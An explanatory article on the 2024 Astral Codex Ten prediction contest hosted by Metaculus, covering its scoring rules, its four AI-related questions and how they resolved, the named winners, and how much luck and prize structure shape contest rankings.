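# The 2024 Astral Codex Ten prediction contest: its AI questions, winners and measures of accuracy

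## How the contest was run and scored

In the ACX 2024 Prediction Contest, about two thousand people submitted probabilities online for several dozen events in the coming year, including the outcome of the US presidential election, a cease-fire in Ukraine and an AI victory in a programming contest. Entries closed on 21 January 2024, and the outcomes became known over the following months. Under the rules, the five highest scorers would receive $2,500.

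Astral Codex Ten (ACX) is the blog of the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander. The contest's host, Metaculus, is a website that collects its users' probabilities for future events and combines them into a single figure for each question, called the community prediction. Manifold, which ran the same questions in parallel, is a prediction market where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so a share's price works as a probability. Traders in these markets used play money.

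### From a blogger's list to a hosted tournament

Alexander had long made predictions at the start of each year and graded them at the end. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Grading My 2021 Predictions* (2022) lists earlier years back to 2014. Readers joined in with Astral Codex Ten's *Predictions For 2022* (2022), when two graduate students, Sam Marks and Eric Neyman, built a form that let anyone answer the same questions. Entrants promised not to look at prediction markets and to spend at most five minutes on each question. Blank answers defaulted to Alexander's own number. The prize was a free subscription and a mention on the blog.

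The first contest had 508 participants and 71 questions. According to Alexander's *Who Predicted 2022?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), a participant pointed out mistakes in the official answers after the prize emails had gone out. One mistake was to treat Nancy Pelosi's announcement that she was giving up the Democratic leadership as a retirement from Congress. Alexander honoured both the original and the corrected answers, so seven people were counted as top-five finishers.

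Alexander wrote more formal rules for the second year's contest. Astral Codex Ten's *2023 Prediction Contest* had 50 questions and two ways to play: Blind Mode, which kept the old restrictions, and Full Mode, in which entrants could research as long as they liked and study everyone's anonymised blind answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reported about 3,300 entrants in Blind Mode and 460 in Full Mode. Metaculus also posted the questions, but according to its *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022), only entries on Alexander's Google Form could win, and Alexander decided how every question resolved. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320* reported that an ambiguity in the scoring criteria had produced two different lists of winners.

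Alexander was too busy to run the 2024 contest and "outsourced it to Metaculus", as he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Do Prediction Markets Have An Election Problem?* in late January 2024. He had linked the contest in an open thread and meant to promote it again, but missed the deadline. Metaculus, which called itself the "host institution" in *Share Your 2024 Forecasts* (2024), reported more than 1,000 forecasters two days before entries closed. The best available figure for the final number of entrants is 2,087, from *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*, in which an entrant who writes the forecasting blog Entropic Thoughts said he had placed 138th in 2024. That is well below the 2023 turnout, which may be partly because the contest got little publicity.

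The arrangement continued, and before the 2026 edition Alexander joked in Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* that "co-running" had moved towards Metaculus doing all the work and giving him the credit.

### The questions

The contest opened on 1 January 2024. Most questions had a yes-or-no answer, but a few, such as the one on the Mexican presidential election, had several options, and forecasters divided 100% among them. Each question came with criteria, written in advance, for officially deciding whether the event had happened.

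Small changes in those criteria could change a forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader who blogs about forecasting and AI, went through the whole list in *2024 ACX Predictions* (2024). He would have given 3% to a full-scale Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which earlier contests had asked about. The 2024 version asked about ten or more deaths in conflict between the two sides' armed forces, accidents included, and he started from 5%. A cease-fire in Ukraine counted only if it was complete, began in 2024 and held for 30 days.

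Sources differ on the number of questions. Zvi wrote in early January that Metaculus listed 37 but that he could find only 36, including one about NASA's Artemis II mission. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *2024 ACX Predictions* supplied the missing one, on whether a member of Congress would introduce a bill limiting the use of large language models. Metaculus withdrew the Artemis question on 10 January, leaving 36, the number in Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest Halfway Review* (2024). The rules page, Metaculus' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024), gives a total of 42, with no breakdown that would explain the difference.

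The withdrawn question asked whether a crewed Artemis II flight would approach the Moon in 2024, and NASA had just announced that the mission would not fly that year. If Metaculus had kept the question, scores on it would mostly have reflected who returned to update their answer. Alexander had applied a similar policy in 2023, dropping any event that happened before entries closed.

### Three weeks of forecasting, one snapshot

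Entrants could change their forecasts as often as they liked until 11:59 pm Pacific time on 21 January. Metaculus then took a snapshot of every standing forecast, and only those forecasts determined the contest ranking. People could keep updating all year, but later forecasts counted only towards Metaculus' ordinary medals and leaderboards. Metaculus warned readers that the leaderboard on the contest page therefore did not show who was winning the contest.

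Metaculus hid the community prediction, which combines the individual forecasts, until 1 February, eleven days after the snapshot. It uses hidden periods because the community prediction is more accurate than most of the forecasters who contribute to it, so anyone could earn a decent score by copying it.

Entrants could still look at Manifold, though, where prices on the same questions were public throughout, and the 2024 rules had no Blind Mode to forbid it. Zvi did so openly. He wrote down a probability without seeing any market, checked Manifold, then decided what to enter on Metaculus. For Artemis II, a mission he had first heard of minutes earlier, his initial figure was 85%, Manifold stood at 17%, and he entered 22%. On whether Benjamin Netanyahu would remain prime minister of Israel throughout 2024, he went from 25% to 40% after finding the market at 53%. Many of the "individual" forecasts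 in the snapshot were probably influenced by market prices in this way, but nobody can now say how much.

The contest rules name 21 January as the only date that counts, but Metaculus lists a "spot scoring time" of 1 February for the programming question, RyanBeck's *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (2024). A spot score evaluates only the forecast standing at one chosen moment, which by default is when Metaculus reveals the community prediction. Metaculus gives no reason for the discrepancy.

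Entrants could do nothing more after the snapshot. Metaculus ruled on the programming question on 5 January 2025, for example, and planned to announce the winners early that year. First place paid $1,000, second $625, third $375, fourth $300 and fifth $200. Metaculus noted that this fixed split differs from its other tournaments, where payouts follow the scores more closely.

### Two ways to score a probability

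Anyone comparing forecasters across contests will usually reach for the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

Brier score = [(f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … + (fₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here f is the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

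The contest ranking used a different measure, the peer score, which Metaculus had introduced only in late 2023. Its predecessor compared each person with the community prediction, and since Metaculus found that most people lost that comparison, many of them found it demoralising. The peer score compares a forecaster with the other individuals on the same question instead. The definition in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* comes to this:

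peer score = 100 × [ln p − (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]

In this formula, p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the N other forecasters gave to it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Higher scores are better, and the scores on any one question add to zero.

In an invented example, three people forecast an event that does not happen. Anna gives it a 10% chance, Ben 16% and Carla 24%, so the probabilities that enter the formula are 0.90, 0.84 and 0.76.

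| Forecaster | Forecast | ln p | Peer score | Squared error (Brier) | Peer score had the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | −0.105 | +11.9 | 0.010 | −67.3 |
| Ben | 16% | −0.174 | +1.6 | 0.026 | +3.2 |
| Carla | 24% | −0.274 | −13.5 | 0.058 | +64.0 |

Anna's score is 100 × [−0.105 − (−0.174 − 0.274) / 2], or +11.9. The three scores add up to zero. The last column shows how lopsided the stakes are on an unlikely event. Anna stood to gain about 12 points if it did not happen and to lose 67 if it did.

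Ben comes out slightly ahead either way. Forecasts in the middle of the group generally have this advantage, and Metaculus gives it as one reason why the community prediction, which is a median, tends to have a positive peer score.

Logarithms also make the peer score far harsher than the Brier score on confident mistakes. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 99% and 99.9%, and it does not happen. Their squared errors are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, a gap worth 230 points on the peer scale. Metaculus only accepts forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, which caps the loss on a yes-or-no question at 691 points. The median peer score on the site was +2 as of November 2023, so one bad miss can cancel out many modest successes.

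### Adding up, and leaving questions out

Metaculus ranked entrants by the sum of their peer scores on all the questions they had forecast. It did not take into account coverage, which is the share of a question's lifetime during which a person has a forecast standing. Metaculus normally includes coverage to encourage people to forecast early. In this contest, a forecast entered or updated on the last evening counted as much as one made on New Year's Day, and it could draw on three more weeks of news.

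A skipped question counted as zero, which was also the average score on every question, so skipping put a person level with the average forecaster. In the example above, Carla would have scored higher by skipping the question, and Anna would have scored 11.9 points lower.

Metaculus ranked forecasters by their total score, not their average, so the number of questions they answered mattered. A forecaster who averaged +10 on the 12 questions she knew best would finish with 120 points, while one who averaged +5 on all 36 would finish with 180. Ranking by average score would reverse their order. The first forecaster would have gained by answering the other 24 questions if she could have beaten the average forecaster on them, even slightly.

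That is hard for a forecaster to judge. If Anna is right that the chance is 10%, her expected score is 0.9 × 11.9 − 0.1 × 67.3, or about +4. By the same arithmetic, Ben expects +1.8 and Carla +5.1. All three expect to gain, even though the gains and losses cancel out. An honest forecaster's expected peer score, calculated from their own probability, is never negative. So the only good reason to skip a question is a suspicion that one's own forecast is worse than other people's.

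Some successful entrants in earlier years had acted on that suspicion. A third-place finisher in 2022, quoted in *Who Predicted 2022?*, described "skipping all the questions I would clearly be average or worse at", and added that there were a lot of them. The 2023 winner of Blind Mode, a data analyst from Chicago, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 323* that he had gone with his gut and skipped questions. The 2023 rules gave an average score for a blank but required entrants to answer a quarter of the questions, while the published rules for 2024 set no minimum.

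## What the AI questions asked and how they resolved

Four of the contest's 36 questions were about AI. One was about a programming contest, two were about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and one was about the US Congress. None was about when a named model would be released. Zvi wrote that he would not have thought to ask these questions, except perhaps the one about programming. In the same post as his contest forecasts, he also gave a probability that GPT-5 would start training in 2024, but that prediction came from the podcast Hard Fork, not the contest.

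### An AI winning on Codeforces

Codeforces is a website that hosts live programming contests. Entrants write code to solve algorithmic problems and earn more points for solving them faster. RyanBeck's question was whether an AI would win one of these contests in 2024.

When Zvi made his forecast in early January, the best AI systems were at about the 85th percentile of Codeforces competitors. He thought improving from there to the 99.99th percentile would take much more than a year. His blind forecast was 10%, and he kept it after seeing that Manifold was at 16%.

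Entropic Thoughts, who admitted to having no idea how Codeforces contests work, considered three cases. He gave a 70% chance that AI would stay below the best humans, 10% that it would match them and 20% that it would surpass them. He put its chances of winning in those cases at 5%, 20% and 90% respectively. The total is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.90, or 23.5%, and he entered 24%. More than three quarters of that comes from the last case, so his disagreement with Zvi was mostly about whether AI could overtake the best programmers within a year.

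AI got much closer than Zvi's reasoning suggested it would. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives estimated Codeforces ratings for several of the company's models. GPT-4o, which had no special training in reasoning, scored 808 (11th percentile). The reasoning model o1 scored 1673 (89th percentile), and an early version of its successor, o3, scored 2724 (99.8th percentile). The rating reported when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 was 2727.

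That is still not a contest win. Codeforces ratings work much like Elo ratings in chess, where the estimated chance that competitor A finishes above competitor B depends on the gap between their ratings:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

To win a contest, a competitor has to finish above everyone else who entered. A competitor rated 2727 has about a 17% chance of finishing above one rated 3000. The top human rating at the end of 2024 was 3985, according to Manifold's *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces*, and the chance of finishing above that person is about 1 in 1,400.

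The o3 rating also came from simulations. OpenAI ran the model on twelve past contests, held between December 2023 and August 2024, and worked out where it would have placed. The model could submit ten solutions to each problem, and OpenAI counted the problem as solved if any of them passed the full set of tests, whereas human competitors see only preliminary test results during a contest. But OpenAI gave o3 no credit for speed. It assigned the model the median score of the humans who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts, and it estimated that using the model's real thinking time would have raised its rating.

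o3 performed strongly but fell short of the best human competitors. It solved 73 of 102 problems (72%), counting the parts of split problems separately, and did not complete any of the twelve contests. The best humans solved more than 85%. OpenAI placed o3 among the top 200 active competitors in the world.

OpenAI entered one live competition in 2024, the International Olympiad in Informatics, with a version of o1 specially trained for it. The system had the same ten hours and limit of 50 submissions per problem as the human contestants. It scored 213 points out of 600 and finished in the 49th percentile, although its simulated Codeforces rating was in the 98th. The two percentiles are consistent because the olympiad's contestants are much stronger than the average Codeforces contestant.

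By the time OpenAI announced o3, Codeforces had already banned most of the AI use that could have led to a win. In September 2024 its founder, Mike Mirzayanov, banned the use of AI to solve problems in rated rounds, even for people taking part out of competition. Entrants could still use it to translate a problem statement or complete minor bits of code. The Decoder reported that the ban followed the release of o1. Mirzayanov acknowledged that he could not strictly enforce every rule in an online contest, so a secret AI entry remained possible.

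Zvi and Entropic Thoughts had both treated the question as one about ability alone, without mentioning the possibility of a ban. The community prediction had fallen to 0.8% by the time the question closed, and the question resolved No.

### Publishing information about Q*

Q*, pronounced "Q-star", was the name that press reports in late 2023 gave to an unreleased OpenAI model. Some people at the company reportedly saw it as a possible breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most economically valuable work. According to the summary of the reports in Manifold's *Will OpenAI Release a Chatbot Using the Q\* Algorithm in 2024*, the model could solve some mathematical problems, but only at grade-school level.

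The reports came out after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. People were already betting on the reasons for the firing, as Alexander described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023). The contest question, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI publish information describing Q\* (Q-Star) in 2024?* (2024), drew 618 forecasters, the most of the four AI questions but fewer than a third of the contest's entrants.

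Zvi reasoned that OpenAI published few papers and would have reason to keep Q* quiet if it was worth discussing at all. But the question seemed to set a low bar for what counted as a description, so his blind forecast was 35%. He then lowered it to Manifold's 26% because he thought he had underestimated the chance that Q* was not real.

The blogger behind Entropic Thoughts first estimated how often a company acknowledges a leaked discovery within a year. He had no data and guessed 70%, since an announcement would be "great publicity". He then lowered his forecast to 46% because he thought OpenAI surely had many experiments running and might decide to talk about a different one.

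Much of what had been rumoured did arrive. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning technology code-named Strawberry, and linked it to Q*. One of its sources compared Strawberry to the Self-Taught Reasoner, a Stanford method in which a model improves by generating its own training data, according to the passage quoted in Manifold's *Is the Q-star misterious technique claimed by openAI the same as Quiet-STaR*. OpenAI released o1 in September.

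Traders then argued about whether this settled the matter. In Manifold's *Is OpenAI's Q\* real?*, one trader traced Q\* through Strawberry to o1 and called the link "pretty clear". Another thought the connection likely. Neither expected OpenAI to confirm it.

Most traders on Manifold evidently made the same distinction, believing that Q* was real but not expecting OpenAI to publish a description of it. At some point after the Reuters story, the market on whether Q* was real stood at 90%, while the copy of the contest question stood at 21%. The separate market on a chatbot using Q* also resolved No, even though people could by then use o1 in ChatGPT.

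The wording probably decided how this question resolved. OpenAI released a reasoning model, o1, and published information about it, but not under the name Q*. If the question had asked whether OpenAI would release a model with the abilities that rumours attributed to Q*, the answer would probably have been Yes. This assumes that o1 is linked to Q*, for which the evidence is Reuters' reporting and traders' inferences. If the two were unrelated, the answer was No on any reading.

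The forecasters were each about half right about what would happen. Entropic Thoughts expected OpenAI to want publicity for its work, which it did, but he had also allowed that the company might share something else instead. Zvi correctly expected OpenAI to stay silent about Q*, although it avoided the name more than the technology. The community prediction had fallen to 2% by the time the question closed.

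### Sutskever and the Superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist. In July 2023 the company put him and Jan Leike in charge of a new team, Superalignment, to deal with the dangers of AI far more capable than people. According to Quartz, OpenAI said it was dedicating 20% of its computing power to this work over four years.

In November Sutskever was one of the board members who moved to fire Altman, and he soon said he regretted it. He did not return to the board after Altman came back, and the company was "discussing how he can continue his work", as Metz (2024) later recounted in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Forecasters in January therefore had to judge whether Sutskever would keep his job for another year despite his awkward position.

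The criteria, which Manifold's *Will Ilya Sutskever still lead OpenAI's Superalignment team* reproduces, were careful:

- The question would resolve Yes if Sutskever was still serving as the team's leader at the start of 1 January 2025.
- Leading meant having "a primary and active role" in guiding the team's direction, decisions and activities. It was enough for OpenAI to describe his role as leading, but it did not have to.
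- A new name for the team would not matter if OpenAI announced that its core responsibilities were the same.
- The question would resolve No if credible sources reported that he no longer led the team and none reported that he had returned to lead it.

Under this definition, sharing the leadership with Leike was no obstacle to a Yes.

Zvi thought Sutskever believed that very powerful AI was close and saw OpenAI as the place that mattered, so he would want to stay. Zvi lowered his estimate to allow for the ways the question could technically fail and arrived at 60%, the same as Manifold's price. Entropic Thoughts drew on personal experience of how often people leave uncomfortable jobs within a year, guessed 40% for normal people and 60% for "hyper-rational" ones, and took the average.

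On 17 January, the news site Axios reported that Altman was not sure of Sutskever's exact employment status. A trader on Manifold posted the story and asked how a chief executive could be unsure about that. Zvi had checked the price, then 60%, over a week earlier, so his figures could not have reflected the story. Anyone who saw it still had four days to lower their forecast on Metaculus before entries closed.

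Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned the same day. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its work into other research efforts. The question could not resolve Yes under the clause about a new name, because no single team carried on with the same responsibilities and Sutskever no longer worked at the company. Under the published criteria, the answer could have changed from No only if he had returned to lead the team before the end of the year. The community prediction in Metaculus' *Will Ilya Sutskever still lead OpenAI's Superalignment team* fell to 1% while the question was still open.

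### A bill to limit language models

The fourth question asked whether a member of Congress would introduce legislation limiting the use of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Any one of the 535 members could resolve the question as "yes" by introducing such a bill, even if it did not pass.

Zvi had missed this question, so he gave no forecast. Entropic Thoughts entered 55%, which he said was "based on nothing in particular". He noticed that the question had very few requirements for the legislation, so it could resolve Yes in many ways. But he also thought the excitement about LLMs might fade during the year as people got used to them.

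Metaculus' *Will a member of the United States Congress introduce legislation* (2024) resolved Yes on 19 March 2024, with the community prediction at 56% at the end. On the other three questions, forecasters had become nearly certain by the close because the year was running out or the news had already settled the matter. On this question, they either did not see the decisive bill coming or could not tell whether it would count.

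It is unclear which bill decided the question. Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Introduce Slew of Standalone AI Bills*, a summary by a law firm, describes several from about that time:

- The NO AI Audits Act, introduced on 15 March, would limit the use of AI at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority.
- The AI CONSENT Act, introduced on 19 March, would require online platforms to get people's informed consent before training AI models on their personal data.
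- A third bill would stop employers from using automated decision systems in certain ways.

The AI CONSENT Act meets the date requirement, but it restricts how companies train models, not how anyone uses them. The NO AI Audits Act limits use, but it applies to AI in general. Whether either act could count depended on how strictly one read the question.

Metaculus had asked nearly the same question about 2023. *Will a member of the United States Congress introduce legislation* (2022) resolved No, with the community at 1% by the end. Anyone who treated that result as a guide would have given 2024 too low a probability. One year is very little evidence, and Congress was paying more attention to AI by 2024.

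### Scoring the January forecasts

The table compares January forecasts on the three questions that Zvi, Manifold's traders and Entropic Thoughts all covered. The Manifold figures are the prices Zvi found in early January. The squared error follows each forecast, and the bottom row gives the Brier score.

| Question | Outcome | Zvi, blind | Manifold | Entropic Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins a Codeforces contest | No | 10% (0.010) | 16% (0.026) | 24% (0.058) |
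| OpenAI publishes information on Q* | No | 35% (0.123) | 26% (0.068) | 46% (0.212) |
| Sutskever still leads the team | No | 60% (0.360) | 60% (0.360) | 50% (0.250) |
| **Brier score** | | **0.164** | **0.151** | **0.173** |

The community prediction would be a useful fourth column, but the 0.8%, 2% and 56% given above are closing figures, which reflect months of news that nobody had in January.

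The question about Sutskever's departure accounts for 73% of Zvi's total error and 79% of Manifold's, but only 48% of Entropic Thoughts'. Without it, Zvi would have scored 0.066, Manifold 0.047 and Entropic Thoughts 0.135. If Sutskever had stayed, Zvi would have scored 0.098 and Manifold 0.084. Entropic Thoughts would still have scored 0.173, because a 50% forecast gives an error of 0.25 either way.

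This does not show that 60% was a bad forecast, because a forecaster who correctly put the chance at 60% would still have the larger error four times in ten. The Axios story is better evidence that 60% was too high by the time entries closed, but it had not been published when Zvi recorded his forecast.

Zvi did slightly better with the forecasts he intended for Metaculus than with his blind ones. Using Manifold's 26% for Q* lowers his Brier score to 0.146, assuming he entered 60% for Sutskever. The peer score ranks the three columns in the same order as the Brier score. Over the three questions, Manifold would finish about 6 points ahead of Zvi's blind forecasts, which would finish about 13 points ahead of Entropic Thoughts.

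Differences this small on three questions are very weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. None of the three events happened, so lower probabilities always scored better, and someone who put 10% on everything without reading the questions would have scored 0.01. The Congress question resolved yes, so 10% there would have given a squared error of 0.81. Entropic Thoughts put 55% on it, for a squared error of 0.203, which brings his average over all four AI questions to 0.180.

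## Who won, and how much a win shows

Alexander had meant to name the winners in January 2025, when he opened the next contest, but he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest* that there were "some complications" and that Metaculus had asked him to wait. He named them in February in *Open Thread 369*, where he apologised for the delay and said some scores had needed recalculating. He did not say which scores or what was wrong with them, and Metaculus does not seem to have published a reason either. It was the third contest in a row with some trouble over the results.

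### The winners who replied

Alexander listed only the winners who had answered his email, and there were three of them. He gave no ranks. Neither he nor Metaculus appears to have published an official top five, so the other prizewinners remain unknown, as does the order of the three he named:

- ErrorMargin is a quantitative trader who spends time in or around London. He said he had "only dabbled in predictions before" but had worked on this contest with a friend and put much more effort into explicit modelling.
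- Lasse Schettlinger, from Germany, was studying for a master's degree in quantitative economics and paying for it by working as a croupier. Alexander's note does not mention his method.
- J works in London as a quantitative analyst of equity options. He wrote a retrospective on the 2024 contest for his blog and posted his models and predictions for 2025.

Two of the three winners work in quantitative finance, and at least two of the three used models. That may well have helped, but nobody has counted the traders who built models and finished in the middle of the field. The previous year's winners had little in common with these three. Astral Codex Ten reported that the 2023 Blind Mode winners included an appellate lawyer who said he just followed the news and a trainee surgeon with no forecasting experience.

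### Thirty-six questions and a lot of chance

Suppose a contest has 36 questions and the true probability of every event is 50%. Olga knows this and enters 50% throughout, so her Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens. Paul enters either 40% or 60% on each question, choosing at random. He is always ten points off, and he will still beat Olga if he lands on the right side of 50% on at least 20 of the 36 questions. The chance of that is 31%. (The peer score gives the same threshold of 20.)

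More questions would help Olga. MacKay (2025) did a similar calculation for longer contests in *Who has the best probabilities?* and found that a forecaster who is ten points off has about a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400.

More entrants make Olga less likely to win. If 2,000 people all forecast as Paul does, about 620 of them should finish ahead of her. On average, one of the 2,000 will be on the right side of 28 or more questions by luck alone, which gives a Brier score of 0.204 or better and makes that person look like an outstanding forecaster.

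Most real questions are not coin flips, so this is an exaggeration. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a more realistic tournament, with 300 contestants and 100 questions whose true probabilities ran from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical errors were spread evenly between zero and 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best contestants all gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score, while the less accurate contestants' forecasts varied enough that a few were, by luck, closer to what happened.

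The result depends on how good the best contestants are. When Aldous gave everyone larger errors, between 15 and 45 points, better forecasters won more often than worse ones, but the winner was still less likely than one might guess to be among the few best. He also treated everyone's errors as independent. In practice, as he acknowledged, people read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. This leaves fewer chances for a lucky outlier. On the other hand, the 2024 contest had far more entrants than his simulation and about a third as many questions, some of them closely linked, such as those on US inflation, unemployment and interest rates.

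A winner's margin would be better evidence of skill than the win itself. By MacKay's rule, if two people's forecasts typically differ by ten points, their Brier scores over 100 questions have to differ by more than about 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation. Over 36 questions, the same formula requires a gap of more than 2 × 0.1 / √36, or about 0.033. MacKay won his department's football prediction tournament in 2010 by 0.002, over a colleague who turned out to be copying the bookmakers' odds, and concluded that he had probably been lucky. Nobody can apply this test to the 2024 winners until someone publishes their scores.

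### What fixed prizes reward

Forecasters get the best expected peer score by reporting the probabilities they believe, but the 2024 contest paid people for finishing in the top five, and honest reporting may not give them the best chance of doing so.

Suppose ten independent events each have an 80% chance of happening. The other 1,999 entrants put 80% on every event, and Dana agrees with them. If she also enters 80%, all 2,000 tie, and an equal share of the $2,500 pool is $1.25. If she enters 90% instead, she scores 11.8 points more for each event that happens and 69.3 fewer for each one that does not.

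| Events that happen | Probability | Dana's total peer score | Dana's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | +118 | First |
| 9 | 26.8% | +37 | First |
| 8 | 30.2% | −44 | Last |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | −125 or worse | Last |

Dana's bolder forecasts lower her score by 44 points on average. But they also give her a 38% chance of winning the $1,000 first prize, for an expected value of about $376, and finishing last is no worse for her than finishing sixth.

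The example is artificial, because real entrants disagree and some will also be bold, but the incentive is well known. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes research in which forecasters who care about their rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe, and notes that this also happens in real competitions. According to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), the distortion is greater with fewer questions.

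The January snapshot removed one reason to gamble. In MacKay's tournament, forecasts came in round by round, so people who were behind near the end had a reason to take wild chances, and he recommended collecting all forecasts in advance. ACX entrants couldn't know their standing when they entered, but they could work out that a sensible, honest entry had little chance of making the top five out of so many, which was enough reason to gamble from the start.

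Metaculus acknowledged the problem on its contest page, noting that prizes in its other tournaments "align with proper scoring rules", under which people get the best average score by giving their real beliefs. Metaculus usually divides the prize pool among everyone with a positive total, in proportion to the square of that total. In an example from Sylvain's Metaculus post *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, forecasters with totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 get $762, $190 and $48 from a $1,000 pool. Under this system, someone who expects to come thirtieth can still earn a little by being accurate, and would put that at risk by gambling.

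According to Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring*, Metaculus applied its new scoring system to past tournaments and found that the best forecaster would have received 21% of the prize pool on average. First place in the 2024 ACX contest was worth 40%. Sylvain lists the ACX contest among the tournaments moving to the new system, but the change came in March 2024, after entries had closed, and the contest page still shows the fixed prizes.

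Squaring the totals doesn't remove the incentive altogether. In the example above, it would strengthen the incentive, because whenever Dana came first, everyone else's total would be slightly negative and she would collect the whole $2,500. Metaculus calls the system "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions, and it is doubtful whether 36 partly related ones qualify.

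There is no evidence that any of the three named winners gambled, and no way to tell how many entrants did. But one reader, in a comment on Astral Codex Ten, welcomed the flatter payouts of 2025 because "you no longer have to gamble to be in the money".

### Whether winners do well again

Five of the top fifteen from 2022 entered again in 2023, and Alexander found that they averaged the 88th percentile, or about 395th place. If winning were all luck, they would have averaged about the 50th percentile. He concluded that most winners are around the 90th percentile in skill and owe the rest of their rank to luck.

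That seems about right, though it is based on five people who chose to come back. The top fifteen of 2022 were the best 3% of 508 entrants. On a bell curve, the top 3% average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the 88th percentile is about 1.2 above it, so very roughly half of their lead remained.

An average can also hide a few exceptional forecasters. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, came 7th in 2022 and outscored all but four entrants in both modes of the 2023 contest. Alexander thought these results mostly reflected repeatable skill.

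Peter Wildeford, a leader at the research organisations Rethink Priorities and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has the longest public record in these contests. He came 20th in 2022, then 12th in Full Mode and 65th in Blind Mode in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* announced that he had won the 2025 contest, which had 2,975 participants. His place in 2024 does not seem to be public.

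Luck could have produced the first part of that record. If all of the top twenty from 2022 had entered Blind Mode the next year and forecast no better than average, there would have been about a one in three chance that at least one of them would finish in the top 2%, as Wildeford did. Luck is a less likely explanation for his 2025 win, because by then a reader could have picked him out beforehand. A forecaster of average ability, named in advance, would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of coming first. He probably needed some luck to move from the top twenty to first place, but his win is much better evidence of skill than a win by someone with no earlier record.

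The 2024 results are weak evidence by that standard. ErrorMargin described himself as nearly new to forecasting, and Alexander mentioned no earlier contest results for the other two. The winners are probably well above average, but someone choosing a forecaster for next year would do better to look at several years of scores.

### A high place with a poor score

A contestant's place and score can give very different impressions of the same performance. In 2024, Entropic Thoughts finished 138th out of 2,087, in the top 7%, but his Brier score was 0.21, not far below the 0.25 he would have received for entering 50% on every question.

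Entropic Thoughts had expected to do better. In mid-2024, when only five questions had resolved, he calculated the average score his January forecasts would get if the current community predictions were the true probabilities. He got 0.176 for himself and 0.183 for Zvi. He already considered the contest difficult, because the community's January forecasts came out at 0.167 and he would have expected about 0.12 on easier questions.

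His final score of 0.21 fits that view, as does his high place, which suggests that most other people also found the questions hard. But the gap of 0.034 between his projection and his result is weak evidence that the second half of the year was unusually surprising. By MacKay's formula, chance alone would typically move his average by about 0.03, even if all his probabilities had been correct. One confident miss could account for most of the gap, since a 2% forecast for an event that happens adds 0.027 to the average over 36 questions. He had entered 2% twice, including on whether the US would admit more than 100,000 refugees in the fiscal year, and by the middle of the year he thought that forecast had been far too confident.

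Part of the gap may also come from how he calculated his scores. In Entropic Thoughts' *Quarterly Cup 2024 Q4 Retrospective*, he explained that he now used a script to extract them. The Brier scores he gives there for three earlier 2024 contests are 0.02 to 0.04 higher than in a previous Entropic Thoughts post.

His place should also be treated with caution. He has called placement misleading, because many participants barely try and Metaculus automatically enrols anyone who forecasts on a tournament question. His figure for the field may include people who arrived after the snapshot. For 2025, Entropic Thoughts gives a field of 4,557, but Alexander counted 2,975. If the same proportion held in 2024, the contest had about 1,360 real entrants, which agrees with the estimate of 1,300 to 1,400 from the reader who welcomed the new payouts. In that case, 138th is probably his position on the site's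 leaderboard, and his official rank is unknown.

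## How superforecasters, markets and averaged forecasts compared

Nobody appears to have published a full comparison of forecasting methods for the 2024 contest. After each of the two earlier contests, Alexander ranked ordinary entrants against markets, averaged forecasts and superforecasters (people with a recognised record of unusual accuracy, usually from an earlier tournament). For 2024 he published only a notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 369*, which names winners but gives no scores.

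Traders on Manifold's market *Will Manifold outperform Metaculus in the 2024 ACX Contest?* put Manifold's chance at 18%. The market was to resolve based on Alexander's analysis "if he does one", and otherwise on the next best evidence its creator could find.

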